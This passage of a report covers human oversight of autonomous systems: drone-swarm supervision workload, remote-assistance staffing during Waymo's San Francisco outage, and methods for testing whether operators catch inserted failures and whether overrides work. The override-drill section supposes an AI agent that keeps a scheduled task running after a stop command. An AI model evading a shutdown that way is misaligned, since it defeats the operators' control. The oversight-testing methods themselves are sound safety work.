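The formula assumes that each machine needs its own orders. A play can direct dozens of machines at once, so a playbook could let one person command far more of them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this in November 2021 at an Army urban training site at Fort Campbell. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how two commanders took turns directing a swarm of small drones and ground robots.

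The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. They could point to a building and call a tactic, such as "Surveil", and the software chose suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes. When the commander gave a signal, the vehicles began the opening moves of a mission plan written beforehand. They searched for printed tags representing things like hostile fighters, explosives and intelligence, and some tags could put a vehicle out of action.

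Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using data such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. It counted 60 or more as overload. Over 12 sessions, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) reached that level, although Adams and colleagues give the figure as 3.2%.

They write in their abstract that the estimates crossed the threshold "frequently". That is compatible with the low percentage, because overload occurred in eight of the 12 sessions but totaled only about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams told Mobility Engineering Technology that the overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time" (*One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*).

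The average also hides large differences between sessions:

| Session | Vehicles available | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, second recorded session, indoors because of rain | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | About 90 real, and up to 118 simulated | 0.5% |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | 91 real | 16.2% |
| 16 November, after that | 91 real and 30 simulated | 4.7% |
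| 17 November, first session | Up to 125, real or simulated | 6.1% |

The number of vehicles doesn't explain these differences. On 16 November, important visitors were watching, and the plan was to launch everything at once. Vehicles blocked each other, and the commander had to clear the jams while working out which vehicles were still active. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the communication network kept failing and the commander had only 30 simulated vehicles.

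One commander reported feeling "red lined" when they couldn't trust the software to allocate vehicles and had to pick them one by one. A commander in that position loses the main advantage of plays, and the simple formula becomes relevant again.

The exercise shows that a highly trained person can direct a swarm of about 100 small robots, mostly without overload by this measure, when each order covers many vehicles. But the commander didn't necessarily have 100 real vehicles moving at once. On 16 November, the commander sent out 103 different vehicles over the whole session, some of them simulated. On 17 November, when more than 100 were working at once, all were simulated and couldn't block each other. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the network.

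Two commanders are too few to show how many people could learn the job or how much ability varies. These two had also helped develop the system since 2017, and one fixed a display fault during a session, which most operators couldn't do. Without a comparison group, the exercise also can't show whether adding a second commander would have led to more tags being found or fewer vehicles being lost.

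The workload figures are uncertain too. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a person supervising one aircraft. The estimates therefore can't show moments when the commander had too much to look at, which may be the main risk in this job. But stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload, so some of the overload may not have been real.

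### When every machine asks at once

Suppose a company runs 100 vehicles, and each asks for help once an hour for one minute. That is 100 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 1.7 people busy. Then a common fault makes every vehicle ask every five minutes:

| | Ordinary day | During the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Requests an hour | 100 | 1,200 |
| People needed | 1.7 | 20 |
| Vehicles per person (fan-out) | 60 | 5 |

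Two people would barely be enough, even on an ordinary day. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes with two people on duty and about 13 seconds with three.

During the fault, two people can answer 120 requests an hour, so each vehicle gets help about once every 50 minutes. It drives for four minutes, waits for 45 and gets one minute of help. At any moment, about 90 of the 100 vehicles are waiting. Adding a third person would reduce the wait to about 28 minutes, which is still far too long.

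On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it's safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

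Waymo's account doesn't mention how many cars got stuck. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports from a March 2026 city hearing that more than 1,500 stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One or more cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which those crews needed to get the cars moved.

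Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure". It is sensible for a car to stop and request help when its software is uncertain, but the company has to be able to respond when a thousand cars do this at once. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the waiting-time model, thinks the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote help.

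### What a staffing ratio can tell you

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one person for every 43 cars, though not all the cars will be on the road at once. The assistants answer requests from a shared pool instead of watching particular cars. This is more efficient than assigning 43 cars to each person, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a queue.

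At this ratio, the assistants would be busy less than 70% of the time if each car needed less than about a minute of help an hour. Outsiders can't check whether the cars need that little help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none disclosed how often those staff intervene. Waymo did tell Markey that an answer takes seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before a person responds.

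The overall ratio also doesn't account for differences in skill. About half of Waymo's assistants are in the United States, and only a specialised team among them handles collisions and talks to the police. If about half of the people on duty are also in the United States, at most 35 can deal with an emergency, or one for every 86 cars.

A ratio based on the whole fleet is especially misleading when trouble is concentrated in one city. If all 70 assistants had worked only on San Francisco's 1,500 stalled cars, at one minute per car, they would have needed about 21 minutes to respond to each car once. Many cars would then have reached another dark signal and sent another request.

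### When requests exceed capacity

A company won't keep 20 people on duty for a fault that happens once a year, so it has to decide beforehand what to do when there are more requests than its staff can handle.

It can rank the requests. A car blocking an ambulance should come before one that is unsure about an empty side street. The order also matters because cars can block each other, as Stanford CIS notes in discussing the San Francisco outage. Freeing one car at the front may release five behind it, but the software can detect this only if it analyses the cars together. Waymo told the city hearing that it had since created a system for prioritising problems. Ranking doesn't add capacity, though, so the company should also reserve some staff for the emergency hotline so that the people with the most urgent information don't have to wait behind the cars.

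Machines can also wait in a safe state. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers its request. This works well for one truck, but the place where it waits may not have room for hundreds, and 1,500 stopped cars can block a fire engine. Designers therefore need to test the safe state with the whole fleet waiting at once.

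Another option is to limit the fleet. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre when needed. The company in the earlier example had two people who could support only ten vehicles during the fault, so it would have to take 90 off the road. It should start withdrawing them as soon as requests for help begin to rise, because a vehicle that is already stuck can't leave the road on its own.

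Finally, the company can widen the machines' standing authority so that they send fewer requests. After the outage, Waymo did this by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. If a similar change led each of the 100 vehicles to send a request every 30 minutes instead of every five, the company would need 3.3 people instead of 20.

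The drawback is that the machines get more freedom just when conditions are unusual. The 7,000 crossings don't show whether the cars need the confirmations, because Waymo didn't report how many involved a person or how often that person disagreed with the car. A company should answer both questions from its records before it removes a check, not during a power cut.

When one fault causes all the requests, an operator may be able to answer them with one decision. The operator could order every car in the affected district to treat dark signals as four-way stops for the next two hours, much as the swarm commander used one tactic to direct many drones. But a mistake in that order would also reach every car. It would be safer to try it on a few cars first, and to exclude junctions where police are directing traffic.

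## Testing whether operators can intervene in practice

Organisations calculate staffing on the assumption that the person on duty will notice a problem and deal with it. They can test this assumption by staging a problem and observing how the person responds.

Checklists take less time and expertise than experiments. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples of items an auditor might check under the EU's AI Act, such as whether the system has a stop button. They warn that a system could pass such a checklist even if the people overseeing it rarely catch anything. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also call it an error to treat "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". Experiments have limits too, and Langer and colleagues note that results from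 one workplace may not hold in another. It makes sense to use a checklist for features an inspector can see and to save experiments for testing what people do.

### Choosing the failures

The evaluator starts by writing down which failures the operator is supposed to catch, and the right response to each. For the purchasing firm's buyer and the county's drone operator, the list might include these:

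| Failure | Sign the operator could notice | Right response | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forged invoice gives a new bank account | The firm has never paid that account | Hold the payment and phone the supplier | Until the buyer approves it |
| The agent orders 500 boxes of paper instead of 50 | The quantity is ten times the usual one | Correct the order | Until the buyer approves it |
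| A drone's battery reading sticks at 42% | The number hasn't changed for a minute | Send the drone home | Two minutes |
| A drone drifts towards people on the bank | Its path on the map | Stop it and move it away | 15 seconds |

If the evaluator can't fill in the second column, there is no point in running the test. The designer has to add a sign to the display or stop counting on the operator to catch that failure.

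The list of failures to test should include failures of the automation itself. The nuclear study that Wickens and colleagues criticised tested only a broken valve, not broken procedure software. Somebody who didn't design the system should also contribute to the list, because designers tend to think of failures they have already dealt with. Even then, Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible AI agent might take. A good result is therefore evidence only about failures like those tested.

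### Inserting failures into ordinary work

Many airports already test baggage screeners this way. Their software adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software shows that the threat was fake and records a hit, and the screener checks the bag again without the added picture.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these fake-image tests at a European airport over four years, along with covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the fake images were more likely to catch the real items, but the detection rate for real items was only 79%, lower than for the fakes. Some fake images look artificial, which makes them easier to spot. An organisation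 can use frequent, cheap fake-image tests to compare people or follow changes over time, and occasional realistic tests to find out how much the fake images overstate performance.

Inserting failures also changes how people behave. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and airports add fake threats to about 3% of bags partly to keep screeners alert. A buyer who catches nine of ten forged invoices in a week may do much worse in a year with only one. The evaluator should therefore keep insertions rare. If good results depend on regular insertions, the firm has to continue them once the system is in use.

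Evaluators should insert some failures early in a session and others after a long quiet period. The Swiss security research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which busy airport screeners began to miss more after ten minutes and then got worse at an increasing rate. The EU limits X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. In a two-hour drone watch, the evaluator might insert a failure after five minutes in some sessions, after 110 minutes in others, and not at all in most. Operators should know that tests happen but not when to expect them.

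Testers can safely show operators a fake picture of a bomb on a live system, but they can use a forged invoice there only if separate software cancels the payment. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, such as an unsafe insulin dose that a doctor should reject. It restricts this mode to test environments.

### What to measure

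For each inserted failure, the evaluator records whether the operator noticed it, how long they took to act, what they did, and how it ended. Suppose three operators each have 15 seconds to stop a drone that is drifting towards people. The first reacts in four seconds but stops the wrong drone. The second stops the right one after 17 seconds. The third gives the right order after six seconds, but a slow data link delivers it too late. All three fail to stop the drone in time, but the other measurements show that the county should fix the labels in the first case, the alert in the second and the link in the third.

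A good outcome can also be luck, so it helps to find out what the operator knew. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed, does this by freezing a simulation. At a moment the operator can't predict, the screens go blank and the evaluator asks questions such as these:

- What is drone B's battery level? (perceiving)
- Does it have enough to get home with its reserve intact? (understanding)
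- Will it finish its last section on this flight? (anticipating)

The evaluator compares the answers with the simulator's record, then restarts the simulation. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) brought together 14 reviews covering 38 measurement tools and found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT, although some of the reviews raised concerns about its practicality. An operator who has just answered a question about the battery will probably watch it more closely, so the evaluator should vary the questions and avoid freezing the sessions that measure reactions to inserted failures. SAGAT can't replace those sessions, since an operator may know where a drone is heading and still not know how to stop it.

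### Judgement and readiness to object

The test needs harmless cases too, or a buyer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. Some should look odd, such as a genuine supplier that has changed banks. The hit rate is the share of harmful cases the operator objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases the operator objects to.

People differ widely in how readily they object. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found that individual screeners raised alarms on anywhere from 0% to 19% of bags without a fake threat. A few of those alarms may have been for real prohibited items. A screener who raises more alarms will also tend to catch more threats, without necessarily being better at telling them from harmless objects.

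Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each case gives the operator some impression of danger, that harmful cases give a stronger impression on average, and that the operator objects when the impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the harmful and harmless cases are to that operator:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For 80% hits, z is 0.84, and for 10% false alarms it is −1.28, so d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. An operator who objected to harmful and harmless cases equally often would have a d′ of zero.

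Suppose the firm tries two ways to help a buyer who starts with these rates:

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| After the instruction "When in doubt, reject" | 90% | 20% | 2.1 |
| After adding each supplier's payment history to the screen | 90% | 10% | 2.6 |

The payment history helps the buyer tell a forgery from a real invoice, while the instruction only lowers the buyer's threshold. The earlier example assumed that 0.2% of proposals are harmful, each harmful action costs 10,000 and each blocked harmless one costs 100. On those assumptions, the instruction would catch two more harmful actions in 10,000 proposals, saving 20,000, but block 998 more harmless ones, losing 99,800. It would be worthwhile only if a harmful action cost about 50,000 or more.

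### How many failures to insert

If the firm wants to be 95% confident that its reviewers miss fewer than 5% of failures, they have to catch 59 out of 59 inserted failures. If they really missed 5%, the chance that they would catch all of n inserted failures is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 failures and 4.8% for 59.

Nuclear engineers use the same formula to decide how many times to run a reactor simulation, as *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* (2015) explains. Hallee (2019), in *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU*, lists the larger samples needed if the test allows some misses. The last column below shows how often good reviewers, who miss only 2%, would pass:

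| Misses allowed | Failures to insert | Chance that good reviewers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% |

The shortest test fails most good reviewers, so a longer one may be worthwhile. The evaluator has to choose a row before starting. An evaluator who plans 59 insertions, sees one miss and then continues to 93 gives poor reviewers a second chance to pass, and can no longer claim 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below 1%, reviewers would need to catch 299 out of 299 insertions.

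Comparing individuals also takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake images per screener gave a rough ranking. They recommend a more reliable measure if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. That took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the period. A firm with only one buyer would need more than a year to test that buyer with 59 forged invoices if it inserted one a week.

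### When the trials aren't independent

The figure of 59 also assumes that the results are independent. If six operators face ten failures each, the results are probably related, because an operator who misses one failure is more likely to miss another.

Statisticians describe this similarity with a number, ρ, that runs from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, where m is the number of trials per person:

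design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. The 60 trials then provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. Even if the operators catch every failure, the county can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 13%. To match 59 independent trials, it would need about 166 trials, which would take 17 operators at ten trials each.

Giving the same six operators more trials would help only up to a point. If ρ is 0.2, their results could never provide more information than 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 independent trials. In most educational studies ρ is between 0 and 0.2, but drone operators may differ, so the county should estimate it from its own results. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers avoided the problem by showing each tester only one dangerous command.

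The failures used in a test can also resemble each other. If buyers catch 59 forged invoices that all misspell the supplier's name, the test shows that they notice misspelled names, but they may still miss a forgery that spells the name correctly.

### Finding out why an operator didn't act

Suppose the buyer notices that an invoice is forged and pays it anyway. The framework for human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. To intervene, a person needs authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention has to be feasible. The framework also includes situation awareness and coordination with others who share the job.

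The evaluator can test authority by having the buyer try to hold a payment while logged in to their own user account, since the software may block this even if their job description allows it. To test skill, the buyer can try the same thing at a quiet time with someone watching.

A buyer who can hold a payment but doesn't may be unwilling, perhaps because the last needless hold led to an argument with the owner. An interview may not reveal this, since most people believe they would speak up. Sending the buyer a doubtful invoice marked "urgent" is a better test. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a tougher test that gives deliberately misleading information to reviewers when they disagree with the AI. If reviewers then give in without checking, they provide little protection.

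An operator can intervene in practice only if they have enough time and can accept the consequences. If holding one payment freezes all the others until Monday, the buyer may reasonably decide to risk letting it through.

Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on their framework in four fields. In the hiring example, it revealed that two people who shared a responsibility might each leave it to the other. The trials showed that the template can help people find gaps in a plan, but they didn't measure whether filling those gaps improved oversight.

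### Drilling the override

Inserted failures show whether people try to use the override, but the firm also needs a drill to find out whether it works. The firm should stop the real system when a stop will do little harm, and measure the time from pressing the button until the last agent has stopped. The drill has failed if 25 of the 26 agents stop but the other has left a scheduled task that runs at midnight.

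Some drills should take place in awkward conditions, such as during a shift change, over a poor data link, or when the buyer has only a phone. They should also include the other alarms that a real failure would set off. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left these out.

The drill should continue until the system is working normally again. The ICO suggests having a fallback and agreeing how long it will be used while developers fix the AI. If the firm plans to pay suppliers by hand for two days, it should try this to find out whether staff still know how. The firm should also test restarting the agent, because the agent might repeat payments that people have already made.

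### Comparing the team with its parts

An operator can do well on all these tests and still add nothing to what the machine would achieve alone. To find out, the evaluator gives matched sets of cases to the machine, the person, and the two together. Suppose the purchasing firm tests its automatic payment check on 50 harmful and 450 harmless payments, with these results:

| | Harmful payments missed | Harmless payments blocked |
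|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 5 | 10 |
| Buyer alone | 15 | 30 |
| Buyer who can overrule the check | 8 | 15 |

The check does better alone than with the buyer, because the buyer approves some harmful payments that the check would have blocked. A test that left out the top row would make the arrangement look successful, because the buyer does better with the check than without it. The firm could let the buyer block more payments but not release the ones that the check has blocked.

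Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" to mean that a person and an AI system together do better than either alone, and treat it as the most demanding standard of oversight. A firm may reasonably settle for less, for example by keeping the buyer to take over when the check fails. It should then test how well the buyer takes over, and not count the buyer as an extra safeguard on routine payments.

### Reading the override rate

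Once the system is in use, the rate at which people overrule it does not show how many harmful actions they miss. Suppose the buyers at two firms each reject 1% of their agent's proposals, and every proposal they reject is harmful. At one firm, 1% of the proposals are harmful, so the buyer catches them all. At the other, 10% are harmful, so nine harmful actions in every 100 proposals go ahead.

Both firms have the same override rate, but inserting failures quickly reveals the difference between them. Of 20 forged invoices, the buyer at the first firm would catch all or nearly all, and the buyer at the second about two. A high override rate is equally ambiguous, since the machine may be bad or the operator may distrust a good one. Harmless test cases help distinguish these two causes.

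The UK regulator, the ICO, treats a reviewer's constant agreement with an AI system as a reason for closer scrutiny. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) relays the ICO's advice to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who rubber-stamps the rejection of every candidate the software has marked red. Those decisions legally count as solely automated, even though a person approved them.

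To make such checks possible, the system should record what the machine proposed, what the person decided and why, how long they took, and what information they opened. The time taken can reveal that a reviewer approved something without reading it, such as a ten-page contract approved in three seconds.

A log of overrides doesn't include the harmful actions that people approved, so someone independent should also examine a random sample of approvals. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and the firm can use it to decide how many approvals to sample.

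### An acceptance checklist

The people accountable for the system should agree on the thresholds before testing begins, or they will be tempted to lower them afterwards. The figures below might suit the purchasing agent, but a weapon would need much stricter ones. If a result blocks deployment, the firm can remove some of the machine's abilities, slow it down, improve the display or add staff, and then repeat the test.

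| Item | Evidence | Block deployment if |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to catch | A signed list with the sign, response and time for each | Operators have no way to notice a failure on the list |
| Detection | Inserted failures, with the number fixed beforehand and corrected for dependence | Operators miss any of 59 independent failures, or more than the longer test allows |
| Alertness | Separate results for early failures and those after long quiet periods | The late results fall short, even if the average passes |
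| Judgement | Hit and false-alarm rates on harmful and harmless cases | Operators reach the hit rate only by blocking more than 10% of harmless cases |
| Awareness | SAGAT questions in a simulator | Operators often can't tell what the machine will do next |
| Time and outcome | Timed trials from the first sign of trouble until the action takes effect | Harm regularly occurs before the operator's order takes effect |
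| Ability to intervene | Trials of authority, skill, willingness and feasibility | Any of the four is missing |
| Override | Drills on the real system, including in poor conditions | Anything keeps running, or the system can't reach and hold a safe state |
| Value of the person | Comparison with the machine alone and the person alone | The team does worse than the machine alone |
| Records | A trial investigation using only the logs | Investigators can't tell who or what made a decision |
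| Retesting | A schedule, plus a new test after each major change to software, staff or workload | Nobody has the budget and authority to run the next test |
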